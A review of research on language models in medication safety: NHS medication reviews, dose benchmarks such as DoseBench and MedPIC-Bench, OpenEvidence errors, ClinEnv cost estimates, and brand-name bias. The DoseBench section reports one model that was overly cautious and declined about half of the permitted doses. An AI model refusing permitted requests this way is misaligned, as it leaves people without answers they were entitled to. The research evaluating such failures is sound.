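Letting a model ask for more information may not be enough. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases and made them request each test result. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which included the genetic results that guide treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%. Choosing a cancer treatment is a different task from reviewing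 someone's tablets, but a reviewer that stops asking too early would repeat the methotrexate mistake.

### The clinician saw the model's answer first

The clinician graded each case with the patient's record and the model's analysis side by side on screen. This can encourage over-reliance on the model, and the team estimated its extent.

The team ran the model ten times on each patient. When the model flagged a patient on the first run, it did so again 96.4% of the time. When it didn't flag a patient, it repeated that result only 62.9% of the time. The clinician saw the output of one run on screen. If the clinician had decided independently, that run should have agreed with the verdicts about as often as any other. The team calculates that another run would agree for at most 87.8% of patients, but the run on screen agreed for 95.7%. The clinician's verdicts therefore seem to have moved toward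 the model's by at least 7.9 percentage points.

This correction lowers specificity the most. Based on the team's figures, a fresh run would leave about 45 of the 71 problem-free patients unflagged, reducing specificity from 83.1% to 63%.

The content of the reviews varied even more than the flags. A second language model scored each run from 0 to 1 against the clinician's findings, and on average a patient's ten scores spanned more than half of that scale. Only 27 of 190 patients got consistent results. Little of this variation came from the scorer, whose scores varied about a fifth as much when it scored the same review repeatedly. Running the model several times and keeping only the problems that recur might help, but the team did not try this and had less than a month between fixing the system and losing access to the data.

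No second clinician checked the verdicts, and at least one looks doubtful. The paper counts it as an error that the model recommended a statin to a woman with ischaemic heart disease, because her ten-year risk score was 7.8%, below the 10% threshold for treatment. That threshold is for people who don't yet have heart disease. UK guidance recommends a statin for people who do, so the model was probably right to suggest one, though the dose was too low. The clinician also disagreed with the prescribing safety rules in 22 of 73 cases, though 20 of those 22 had some other problem to fix.

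The missing free-text notes limited the clinician as well as the model, since both worked from the same coded record. The record didn't show why the frail woman had stopped her four drugs. The clinician inferred a deliberate decision, which is the most likely explanation, but the woman's own doctor would have known. Some of the 178 failures are therefore cases where the model's guess differed from the clinician's, which was much better informed about how doctors usually behave.

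### How often a flag is right when problems are rarer

Of the model's 218 flags in this sample, 206 (94.5%) were for patients with a problem. As with rule-based alerts, that share falls when fewer patients have a problem. To estimate the share for ordinary adults, the team used only the last group it had sampled, which was chosen without regard to complexity and had 95 patients after exclusions. The clinician confirmed 46 of the 51 flags in this group and found no missed problems in the other 44 patients. Weighting these results by how often the model flags people in the wider population (46.3%) gives a positive predictive value of 90.2%, a specificity of 92.3%, and a problem in 41.5% of all adults.

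The fall from 94.5% to 90.2% is small because simpler patients set off fewer false alarms and because problems remain very common, at an estimated 41.5%. That estimate may be implausibly high, since it would mean that nearly 900,000 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside need a change to their treatment. The clinician confirmed the problems after seeing the model's reasoning, so some are probably minor ones that an independent reviewer would not have flagged.

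The table shows how the flags change if real problems are rarer. The middle column uses the paper's population estimates, and the right-hand column uses the rates from the repeated runs.

| Patients with a problem | Flags that are right, at 92.3% specificity | Flags that are right, at 62.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 41.5% | 90% | 65% |
| 20% | 76% | 39% |
| 10% | 59% | 22% |
| 5% | 41% | 12% |

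The right-hand column may be too pessimistic, because it applies a rate from a sample of complicated patients to ordinary adults. Even so, a practice that counted only problems worth an appointment could find that most flags waste its pharmacist's time. The table is also lenient, because it counts a flag as right if the patient has any problem at all. In the study's sample, the full advice was right for only 71 of the 218 flagged patients.

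The perfect sensitivity is uncertain too. Finding no missed problems among 44 patients is compatible with up to about 7% of unflagged adults having a problem, in which case the model would be catching about 92% of all problems.

### Changing one fact about the patient

The secure environment did not have the computing power to run the largest models, so the team compared gpt-oss-120b with three smaller open models, all of which scored lower. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its score slightly because it raised more false alarms. This comparison can't show whether stronger models would still misapply medical knowledge.

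Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models, including gpt-oss-120b, on 467 multiple-choice questions about invented patients. The answers to these questions, called MedPIC-Bench, are based on published prescribing rules, such as the American list of drugs that older people should avoid, rather than one clinician's opinion. In 284 questions, the model has to apply a rule to a fixed case. The other 183 change a detail such as age, kidney function or another illness so that the rule starts or stops applying, while keeping the drug options the same wherever possible.

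The models averaged 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones, where every model did worse. They were better at issuing a warning when the new detail made one necessary (57.7%) than at dropping one that no longer applied (37.1%). The apixaban error in the NHS study was also a failure to drop a warning that no longer applied.

In one question, a 73-year-old man has back pain and a creatinine clearance of 52 milliliters a minute, and the task is to pick the painkillers that need a lower dose because of his kidneys. Under the rule, tramadol needs a lower dose only when clearance is below 30, so the correct answer is "None of the above". Lingshu-32B, a medical model, gave his clearance correctly and picked that answer, but then added that tramadol builds up when the kidneys are weak and switched its answer to tramadol. When models wrongly kept a warning, as here, their explanations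 mentioned the changed detail 85.6% of the time.

The question format may exaggerate the weakness. Dropping a warning often meant choosing "None of the above", and models do poorly on that option for reasons unrelated to drugs. Normand and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's score on medical exam questions fell from 85% to 60% when researchers made "None of the above" the correct answer. An answer was also marked wrong if it included one option too many, which a pharmacist would often regard as harmless caution.

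Models scored 84.5% when the changed detail concerned pregnancy, which rules out many well-known drugs, but only 30.0% when it concerned another illness. Structured medication reviews go mostly to older people with several illnesses, so they depend heavily on the kind of detail the models handled worst.

gpt-oss-120b scored 70.7% overall, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the NHS team had not picked an unusually poor model for the job. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 80.7%, and it was the only strong model that dropped outdated warnings (77.9%) at least as reliably as it issued new ones (74.6%). Hou and colleagues credit its habit of stating the condition for each rule and checking the patient against it. It still got both versions of a case right for fewer than half of the 89 linked pairs. *RxEval* (2026), a test of 16 models on detailed hospital cases, also found oversights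 and reasoning errors in the strongest models.

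## Dose errors in AI tools that doctors consult

In the NHS study, a model reviewed whole patient records. Doctors more often type one question, such as how much of a drug to give, into a search tool. In the United States that tool is often OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and uses a language model to write an answer with citations. It is free to US clinicians and earns money from advertising. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports the company's claim that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it, for anything from note-taking to clinical decisions.

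Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches at the school, and four colleagues asked OpenEvidence specific drug-therapy questions. The tool made mistakes in dosing recommendations for a heart medication, and the school lists "a dangerously high drug dose" among the errors. When the team asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health science librarians, notes that earlier work on AI tools had largely overlooked errors in how the tools summarize their sources.

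A doctor can catch a wrong dose in a minute by opening the drug's label. Catching a misapplied study takes longer, because the citation is real and she has to read the paper to see that its patients were different from hers. If she misses a wrong dose and orders it, the prescribing software still checks it against fixed limits, which catch gross overdoses but can miss a dose that is wrong for this patient, as with the clarithromycin order earlier. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools together with other resources, which is sensible but takes up some of the time the tools saved.

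Testing a tool with specific queries can show that it makes dangerous mistakes, but not how often doctors would encounter them. The Wisconsin paper, out by mid-June 2026, also tested an earlier version of the product, before OpenEvidence announced three new models for clinicians in September. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one of the company's models, Darwin, was the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. That score is weak evidence about dose accuracy, because an exam question includes every fact needed to answer it, and a hurried doctor's query often doesn't.

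### What a dose depends on

A mistake in a dose's number or unit can multiply the dose by ten or a thousand. CLOSLER, a website on clinical practice, describes the case of De'Markus Page, a two-year-old who died in 2024 of a potassium phosphate overdose after a hospital missed a decimal point. *Don't stop the heart*, a study of language models and potassium dosing, warns that even small errors in potassium doses can cause lethal heart rhythms. It also criticizes MedAgentBench, a test of AI agents, for checking potassium doses against a single rule, which is far simpler than the decision a hospital doctor makes.

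Many treatments start with a loading dose, a large first dose that raises the drug's blood level quickly, followed by lower maintenance doses that keep it there. If a tool gives the loading dose as the daily dose, the patient gets too much every day. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes the combination of loading and maintenance doses as a source of errors at every stage, from prescribing to giving the drug. It cites a review of one poison center's records that found a 33% error rate with acetylcysteine, an antidote to acetaminophen (paracetamol) overdose that is given in loading and maintenance doses.

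The right dose also depends on why the patient needs the drug. The 82-year-old man from the first example should take 2.5 milligrams of apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation, because of his age and weight. If he had a blood clot in his leg instead, he would need 10 milligrams twice a day for a week and then 5, and the age and weight criteria would not apply. If his doctor asked a tool for the apixaban dose for an 82-year-old man who weighs 58 kilograms, without mentioning the clot, a search would quite likely find the passage on reduced doses, since it mentions age and weight. The tool would then recommend a quarter of the dose he needs in the first week.

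Prescribing systems have fields for kidney function and weight, but a chat tool can use them to calculate a dose only if the doctor types them in or the tool has access to the patient's record.

AI tools can also get a dose wrong by confusing a drug's formulations, the physical forms it comes in. Henry and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the names of 38 drugs and asked for a complete order for each. For diltiazem, a heart drug, GPT-4o wrote 60 milligrams by mouth twice a day. That is right for the 12-hour extended-release form, but the model chose the immediate-release form, which patients take four times a day, so the order supplied half the usual daily amount. It made the same kind of mistake with the antidepressant bupropion, writing an immediate-release order for a 150-milligram tablet that exists only in a slow-release form.

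GPT-4o wrote 38 drug orders, and only 25 (65.8%) were free of errors. The error count overstates its dosing errors because it includes poor abbreviations, such as "SC" where US safety guidance prefers "SUBQ". Two pharmacists found errors about the drug itself in six orders, one of which was the word "puff" for a dry powder inhaler. But the task was easy, since GPT-4o only had to write standard orders and had no patient to consider.

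### One calculation and one wrong input

The label limits for Tylenol, an American brand of acetaminophen, are simple enough to work through in full. Whether someone can take another dose depends on three checks:

- The new dose must not exceed the limit for a single dose.
- Enough hours must have passed since the last dose.
- The new dose plus everything taken in the past 24 hours must not exceed the daily limit.

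Suppose a man has taken two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets at 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., and at midnight his doctor asks an AI tool whether he can have two more. She writes "Tylenol" without the strength, and the tool assumes Regular Strength.

| Check | Extra Strength, which he took | Regular Strength, which the tool assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single dose | 2 × 500 = 1,000 mg (limit 1,000) | 2 × 325 = 650 mg (limit 650) |
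| Time since the last dose | 6 hours (minimum 6) | 6 hours (minimum 4) |
| 24-hour total with the new dose | 4,000 mg (limit 3,000) | 2,600 mg (limit 3,250) |
| Answer | No, wait until 6 a.m. | Yes |

The arithmetic in the right-hand column is correct, so a doctor who checked it would find nothing wrong, but the patient would take a third more than the limit on the label. This mistake is fairly low-risk because 4,000 milligrams is also the general daily maximum for adults, but the same mistake with potassium would not be. The tool could prevent such mistakes by stating its assumption ("for Regular Strength tablets") or by asking which product he took.

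A tool that had a record of the patient taking Extra Strength would also wrongly approve the dose if it applied the general 4,000-milligram maximum instead of the product's lower limit.

### Questions with a missing fact

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested how often language models get dosing questions wrong. Their benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, of which 145 came from Reddit and most of the rest from existing medical datasets. Two people checked each question against the label limits and marked 74 of the proposed doses as allowed and 114 as prohibited. The other 42 questions lacked a fact needed for the answer or required a clinician's judgment. In the main test, eight models answered each question five times without a drug reference, and each model's most common answer counted.

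| Model | Correct answers, all 230 questions | Prohibited doses approved, out of 114 | Unanswerable questions recognized, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| Answering "no" every time | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |

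Accuracy, shown in the first column, is nearly useless for judging safety. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved 55 prohibited doses and GPT-5.6-terra approved 17. When a Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol twice a day, GPT-4o-mini agreed because the daily total came to 4,000 milligrams. It overlooked the single-dose limit of 1,000 milligrams.

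Many of GPT-5.6-terra's errors were overly cautious. Of the 114 prohibited doses, it correctly refused 55 and approved 17, and it must have answered that it couldn't tell for nearly all of the other 42. That answer is much safer than approval, but it could still lead to harm if the person gives up on the tool and takes the tablets anyway. The model also approved only about half of the doses that the label allows.

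Asking again would rarely have exposed these errors. GPT-5.6-terra gave the same answer in 93.6% of its repeated runs, although only 54.8% of its final answers were right, so a second attempt would mostly have given false reassurance. By contrast, the model in the NHS study varied so much from run to run that a second attempt could at least have warned a pharmacist.

Kousar and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a prompt checklist covering the strength, earlier doses, time elapsed, 24-hour total and any missing information. Models became more cautious and approved fewer prohibited doses, but some lost accuracy. The second was to supply facts from the product labels. Accuracy rose, but models became more likely to overlook missing information in the question. Perhaps having exact limits makes a question look answerable. If so, the effect matters for tools like OpenEvidence,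 which work by giving a model sources.

The answer key is good but not perfect. The two annotators agreed on 222 of the 230 questions. They treated one question as unanswerable without knowing when the first dose was taken. It came from someone who had taken 500 milligrams of paracetamol without relief and wanted to take another 500. But the two doses total 1,000 milligrams, which is the key's limit for a single dose, so "yes, if you have had no more than that today" is a reasonable reply whenever the first dose was taken. The word "paracetamol" also suggests that the person was outside the United States, and British packs allow up to 4,000 milligrams a day, while the Extra Strength Tylenol label allows up to 3,000.

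Doctors rarely need help with Tylenol, and five of the eight models are older, fairly small ones that anyone can download. The results are still relevant to doctors' tools, because doctors also leave out details when they type questions, and the rules for prescription drugs have more conditions than the rules for Tylenol.

### Whole treatment plans in intensive care

Intensive care is one of the hardest settings for dosing, because patients take many drugs and their kidney function and blood pressure can change by the hour. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) gave four models seven invented intensive-care cases, with conditions such as septic shock, and asked them to update each patient's medication list. Seven critical-care pharmacists reviewed the lists without knowing which model had written them.

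The reviewers found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 errors per list, depending on the model, and would have continued only 55% to 67% of the drugs. Despite the paper's later date, the team ran the test in the fall of 2023 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, so the results show how early models performed.

The error counts also sound worse than they are because they include every drug that a reviewer would have changed, such as a blood pressure drug taken twice a day where a once-daily one would do. For GPT-4, the typical reviewer found 29 problems across all seven patients. About 19 were drugs that could be improved on in this way, about seven were drugs with no clear reason to be there, and only one was an overt error. For the other models, the typical reviewer found two to four overt errors.

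The share of reviews that reported life-threatening advice ranged from 16.3% for GPT-4 to 57.1% for Claude 2. Each model received 49 reviews, and the abstract mistakenly describes these percentages as shares of the lists. For GPT-4, eight reviews, covering three patients, reported a life-threatening recommendation. If all seven pharmacists had agreed about those three patients, there would have been 21. Specialists reading the same list therefore often disagreed about whether it could kill the patient, and any test of dosing advice in intensive care has to account for that disagreement.

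GPT-4 did better on simpler tests from the same period. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of published studies, cites one in which ChatGPT-4 scored about 84% on drug dosage recommendations, ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, though results varied by disease and organ. In another, ChatGPT-4 agreed with the drug reference Micromedex 81% of the time on which drugs are safe in kidney disease, but the review still describes it as unreliable for use on its own.

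### A dose checker tested by its maker

Companies have started to sell tools that verify doses. On October 29, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reported on research from Doximity, a company that makes AI tools for doctors. Doximity found that its new dose verification tool outperformed general-use AI models, which it described as rife with errors. Doximity sells the tool, ran the comparison and published the result while the big AI companies were moving into health care, so it had a strong interest in this outcome.

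The claim is still plausible, because a program that looks up each dose in a drug reference should beat a model that answers from memory, and DoseBench found that label facts raise accuracy. Before buying, a hospital would need to know whether the general models would match the checker if they had the same reference, and how often the checker flags a correct dose.

A dose checker also examines only the doses in an answer, so it cannot catch a drug or blood test that the tool failed to recommend. Omissions, where the system left out something the patient needed, made up 76.6% of the harmful errors by medical AI systems in the NOHARM study, according to Fortune (2026). NOHARM also found that doctors with AI gave better care than doctors without it, so the omissions are not a reason for doctors to go back to relying on memory.

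### When a dosing tool counts as a medical device

In the United States, software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating patients can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
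- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A dose tool for doctors will usually meet the first three criteria, but the fourth, that the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation, is harder to meet. A doctor can review a dose if the tool shows the label passage, the patient's weight and the calculation, but not if it returns only "5 mg twice daily". Citations help, but the miscarriage answer in Wisconsin also had research behind it, and that research was about something else. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that many doctors will not review the basis even when they can.

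A dose is also a single recommendation, and the FDA used to be wary of software that gives one instead of a list of options. In guidance that it revised in January 2026, the agency said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Many dosing questions have only one appropriate answer, but the software determines when that is the case, and with the apixaban question it would have done so too early.

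The exemption covers only software for professionals, so an app that told patients whether to take another Tylenol would not qualify. Whether a general chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, so a company that does not offer its chatbot for medical purposes may not be subject to the rules, even though doctors ask it about doses every day.

### Reporting a wrong dose

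Device status also determines whether anyone has to report errors. The maker of a medical device must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. For a tool outside the device rules, nobody has that duty, and the FDA learns of a wrong dose only if a doctor, pharmacist or patient chooses to report it.

In August 2026 ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health care providers can now report AI-related risks there whether or not the tool is a medical device. This fills a gap, since reports about one tool from several hospitals could reveal a pattern that none of them would notice alone.

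Voluntary reports will miss most wrong doses. A doctor who notices a wrong dose will usually correct it without reporting it, and one who doesn't notice won't know there is anything to report. If the patient is harmed, the record will show the order the doctor typed, with no sign that the dose came from an AI tool. Investigators would find that out only if they asked her and she remembered.

A useful report of a dose error would include the exact question, the full answer, the date and the version of the tool. Without the question, nobody can tell whether the tool got the dose wrong or the doctor left out the patient's weight. The date and version matter because a pharmacist who repeats the question three months later may be using a different model.

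## AI suggestions without the hospital's drug list or prices

An order for the right drug at the right dose can still fail, because hospitals differ in which drugs they stock, who may prescribe them and what they pay for them. Medical journals and drug labels don't contain this information, and a patient's record contains only a little of it.

### What the patient's record leaves out

The committee that sets a hospital's formulary (in most US hospitals, the pharmacy and therapeutics committee) weighs each drug's effectiveness, safety and cost. It can also restrict a drug's use, for example by requiring an infection specialist's approval for a reserve antibiotic or limiting a cancer drug to one type of tumor. Two hospitals can review the same evidence and choose different drugs because their suppliers offered different prices. Purchasing groups usually negotiate these prices for many hospitals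 at once, and the contract terms are mostly confidential.

Some hospitals post their formularies online, so a few lists have probably ended up in models' training text. They help very little because the model has no information about which hospital a question comes from unless the prompt names it, and hospital committees keep changing the lists.

The patient's record gives hints about what the pharmacy stocks, since it must have had the drugs she received during her stay. A program with a month of records from every ward could reconstruct much of the formulary, but one chart might show only 15 drugs out of a thousand or more. If a drug is missing from the chart, the model can't tell whether the pharmacy doesn't stock it or the patient never needed it.

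The model has to rely on published guidelines, which rank drugs mainly by their effect on the disease. Its suggestion is therefore often medically good but doesn't account for which drugs are on the hospital's list or what they cost there.

### One suggestion on its way through a hospital

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman is in the hospital with pneumonia. The antibiotics work, but she develops diarrhea, and a test finds *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can multiply when antibiotics kill its competitors. Her doctor gives an AI tool her record and asks what to prescribe. It suggests fidaxomicin, 200 milligrams by mouth twice a day for ten days. This is sound advice. Since 2021, US guidelines have preferred fidaxomicin to the older treatment, vancomycin capsules, because the infection returns less often. But the hospital's committee left fidaxomicin off its list of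 approved drugs because of its price.

The doctor types the drug's name into the ordering system and doesn't find it on the usual menu. To order it, she has to fill in a non-formulary request explaining why the patient needs this drug and which listed drugs would be unsuitable.

A pharmacist reads the request. For some groups of drugs, the committee has approved an automatic switch, called therapeutic interchange. If a doctor orders rosuvastatin and the hospital stocks atorvastatin, the pharmacist supplies a matching dose of atorvastatin without calling anyone. Fidaxomicin and vancomycin differ in a way that matters to some patients, so the pharmacist calls the doctor and proposes vancomycin, 125 milligrams four times a day, which the same guidelines accept as an alternative. The doctor agrees because this is the woman's first infection and she is fairly young, and writes a new order. The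 capsules arrive that evening, and the patient and hospital have lost little beyond perhaps half an hour of two people's time.

If the doctor insists on fidaxomicin, a specialist or a pharmacy manager has to approve it. Then the pharmacy has to buy it, which usually takes until the next day, or longer over a weekend. The patient shouldn't wait, so she starts on vancomycin anyway.

Suppose, in round figures, that fidaxomicin costs $230 a tablet and comes in bottles of 20, and vancomycin costs $1.50 a capsule. The full course costs $4,600 with fidaxomicin and $60 with vancomycin. The woman goes home after three days, having taken six tablets, and the pharmacy may not need the other 14 before they expire. US insurers generally pay a fixed sum for a hospital admission, so the $4,600 comes out of the hospital's budget. She needs a prescription for the remaining seven days, and what she pays for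 it depends on her insurer's formulary. Some prescribing systems, such as NYU Langone's in New York, can look up that amount.

One such episode is a nuisance, but a tool that doctors use all day would cause many. If it suggested 200 new drugs a day across a hospital and one in 20 was not on the hospital's drug list, staff would spend about five hours a day on the ten resulting requests. Doctors would probably start ignoring the tool's good suggestions along with the impractical ones, as they do with alerts when many are irrelevant.

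### When the unlisted drug is the right one

Now suppose the patient is 79 and this is her third C. difficile infection in six months. Vancomycin cleared the first two, but the infection kept coming back. She also needs several more weeks of antibiotics for an infected bone. For her, fidaxomicin is well worth requesting.

The arithmetic supports this. In one of the two large trials behind fidaxomicin's approval, the infection returned in about 15% of patients on fidaxomicin and 25% on vancomycin. At those rates, doctors have to treat about ten patients with fidaxomicin instead of vancomycin to prevent one recurrence, which costs about $45,000 more at the prices above. But this woman's risk is much higher than average. If it is 40% on vancomycin and fidaxomicin cuts it by the same proportion, doctors have to treat about six patients like her to prevent one recurrence, at an extra cost of about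 $28,000. A recurrence could put her back in the hospital or, at her age, kill her.

The hospital's pharmacy pays for the tablets, but much of the saving from an avoided admission may go to the patient's insurer. A committee that looks only at the pharmacy budget can therefore make a drug list that is too strict for patients like her.

A tool working only from the hospital's list would probably never mention fidaxomicin, and a tired doctor might not think of it. Systems that steer a model toward listed or cheaper drugs, such as EcoRxAgent, need to allow exceptions for cases like hers. The most useful suggestion would be to request fidaxomicin, giving her recurrences as the reason, and to use vancomycin until it arrives. To suggest this, the model needs the list and must be allowed to recommend drugs that aren't on it.

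### How ClinEnv prices an AI agent's orders

Few tests of medical AI consider what the suggested drugs cost. *CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one that does, built from the records of 3,509 admissions to one US academic medical center. Software splits each stay into stages, each ending in decisions that the hospital's doctors made. At every stage, the model questions up to four simulated sources: the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the files from earlier stays. It then commits to drugs, procedures or diagnoses, and the test scores them against the doctors' decisions.

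None of the four sources is a pharmacist, and the model has no tool for looking up a drug list or a price. The closest it can get to formulary information is asking the nurse which drugs the patient has received.

ClinEnv estimates the daily cost of newly started drugs in five steps:

1. It matches the drug's name to an RxNorm identifier.
2. It goes from that identifier to the National Drug Code of one package.
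3. It looks up the package's unit price in the National Average Drug Acquisition Cost (NADAC) file, in which the US government publishes what retail pharmacies pay on average for a tablet, capsule or milliliter.
4. It finds the drug's defined daily dose, a WHO figure for the average daily amount that an adult takes for the drug's main use.
5. It multiplies the price by the daily dose and adds up the drugs in that stage.

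The two drugs for *C. difficile* show how this works. The prices are the invented ones used earlier, because NADAC prices change weekly and the method is the same at any price.

| | Fidaxomicin | Oral vancomycin |
|---|---|---|
| Package | 200 mg tablet | 125 mg capsule |
| Unit price (invented) | $230 | $1.50 |
| WHO defined daily dose | 400 mg | 2,000 mg |
| ClinEnv's estimate per day | 2 tablets, $460 | 16 capsules, $24 |
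| What the doctor would order per day | 2 tablets, $460 | 4 capsules, $6 |

The estimate is right for fidaxomicin but four times too high for vancomycin, because WHO's figure for vancomycin is far above the usual dose for this infection. WHO created defined daily doses to compare drug use between places and years. They are not recommended doses and don't account for a patient's age, kidney function or reason for treatment.

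The choice of package can also distort the result. Apixaban's defined daily dose is 10 milligrams, and its 2.5- and 5-milligram tablets cost about the same each. The software counts four tablets a day if it prices the smaller one and two if it prices the larger. The 82-year-old man from the first example takes two of the smaller tablets, so ClinEnv could estimate his treatment at double its real cost, depending on which of several valid codes it picked.

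### What the seven models ordered

| Model | Match with the doctors' drug choices (0 to 1) | New drugs per day, all stays | New drugs per day, longer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.097 | $64 | $87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.083 | $72 | $109 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.085 | $50 | $75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.101 | $68 | $51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.082 | $53 | $63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.087 | $41 | $47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.070 | $34 | $31 |

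(Longer stays are those with at least three stages. Several newer models than GPT-5.4 have come out since the test.)

The cost columns don't show which models are better at avoiding unnecessary spending. Gemma-3-12B has the lowest cost but also the worst match with the doctors' choices, so its cost may be low because it orders the wrong drugs.

The bigger problem is that Lu and colleagues give no cost for the drugs that the hospital's own doctors ordered at the same stages. GPT-5.4's drug costs would be high if the doctors' orders came to $30 a day, but low if they came to $100. For laboratory tests, ClinEnv does check the model's orders against the record, and it reports the share of spending that went on unsupported tests, from 4.1% for GPT-5.4-nano to 35.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. The same could be done for drugs, since the record names them.

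ClinEnv also tells the model how many drugs to submit at each stage, and lets it submit drugs only where the doctors made a drug decision. This makes scoring fairer, but it means a model can't raise costs by ordering more drugs than the patient needs, so the cost figures mostly reflect which drugs the models picked.

Averages this high are odd, because common hospital tablets cost well under a dollar a day at retail pharmacy prices. ClinEnv contains 5,571 drug decisions in 9,297 stages, so if the average covers every stage, $64 per stage means more than $100 per drug. A few very expensive drugs could explain that, since a $3,000-a-day drug in one stage out of 100 adds $30 to the average. Pricing errors could also explain it, because a language model does some of the matching. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the median or a list of the costliest orders.

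NADAC is also the wrong price for a hospital because it comes from a survey of retail pharmacies, while a hospital pays its contract price, which may be much lower. Many infusions that only hospitals use have no NADAC price at all. If the software skips drugs it can't price, it treats the most expensive orders as free.

The measure also leaves out the formulary and the patient's share of the cost. A cheap drug that the pharmacy doesn't stock scores better than a more expensive one that it does, even though the cheap drug must be requested and takes a day longer to get. What the patient pays after discharge depends on her insurance, so it may be unrelated to the hospital's cost.

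The missing formulary may also explain a little of the poor match between the AI's choices and the doctors'. In one example, the doctors gave a woman with anemia ferrous gluconate, an iron tablet, and GPT-5.4 chose ferrous sulfate, another iron tablet. ClinEnv scores such a near miss 0.8. The doctors may have had a medical reason, or the hospital's pharmacy may have stocked gluconate instead of sulfate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative can count as a miss.

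Most of the shortfall has other causes, though. Lu and colleagues write that models propose a plausible class of therapy but rarely the specific drug. Their results look worse than that. GPT-5.4 chose the right action (start, stop, switch or adjust) in 56% of drug decisions. Wrong actions score zero, so decisions with the right action must have averaged about 0.17, well below the 0.6 that a drug from the right pharmacological class would earn.

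### Do models favor costly or unusual drugs?

There is strong evidence that models favor brand-name products, and hardly any on whether they choose costlier treatments than doctors do.

*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* by Junya Sato, Daiju Ueda and colleagues. The team wrote more than 177,000 invented patient scenarios covering 123 combinations of a disease and an active ingredient, and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend a product. On average, 5.5 approved products contained the ingredient, but a single product received 97.5% of the first choices. It was usually a brand-name drug that was prominent in Google results and had its own Wikipedia page.

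When the team applied the models' choices to real prescriptions, annual acquisition costs rose by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. Prompting the models for cheaper or generic products changed their choices somewhat, but they still mostly picked a few.

A hospital would avoid nearly all of that increase. The active ingredient was fixed in advance, so the extra cost comes from brand-name versions of drugs that also exist as generics. If a doctor orders Zocor, a hospital pharmacist dispenses whichever simvastatin the hospital buys, and US pharmacies outside hospitals usually substitute generics too. The increase would matter more if a patient bought the product a chatbot named or a doctor insisted on the brand.

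Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, an Italian news report on the same study, adds that the models tended to overlook both recently approved drugs and those that doctors prescribe most often. Pace also reports that some of the suggested drugs were no longer on sale, so a hospital could not fill orders for them. That the models tended to overlook new drugs goes against the worry that AI will push whatever is newest.

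*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the treatments that models recommend in mental health. It concludes that when a model uses brand names, it becomes an "unwitting sales representative" for one manufacturer, whatever causes it to use them.

In the experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot that was cautious about medication and encouraged testing were less likely to leave a doctor's visit with a prescription. Their visits also led to more diagnostic tests. Caution about drugs varied widely between developers' models, which the paper attributes to design choices, since the medical evidence is the same for all of them. A chatbot could therefore reduce a health system's spending on drugs and increase its spending on laboratory tests, depending on who built it.

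None of these studies compares a model's suggestions with a hospital's formulary, and none shows that models choose a costlier ingredient than doctors would for the same patient. A hospital could check both by running the tool on last month's admissions, counting the suggestions that are not on its formulary, and pricing the tool's choices and the doctors' at its contract rates.

### What an advertisement does to the answer

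Advertising could lead a model to favor costlier drugs. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two studies of commercial influence or repeated brand choice in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic steering. A team led by Mahmud Omar and Girish Nadkarni at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai has since tested for such steering directly, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published the results on November 11, 2026.

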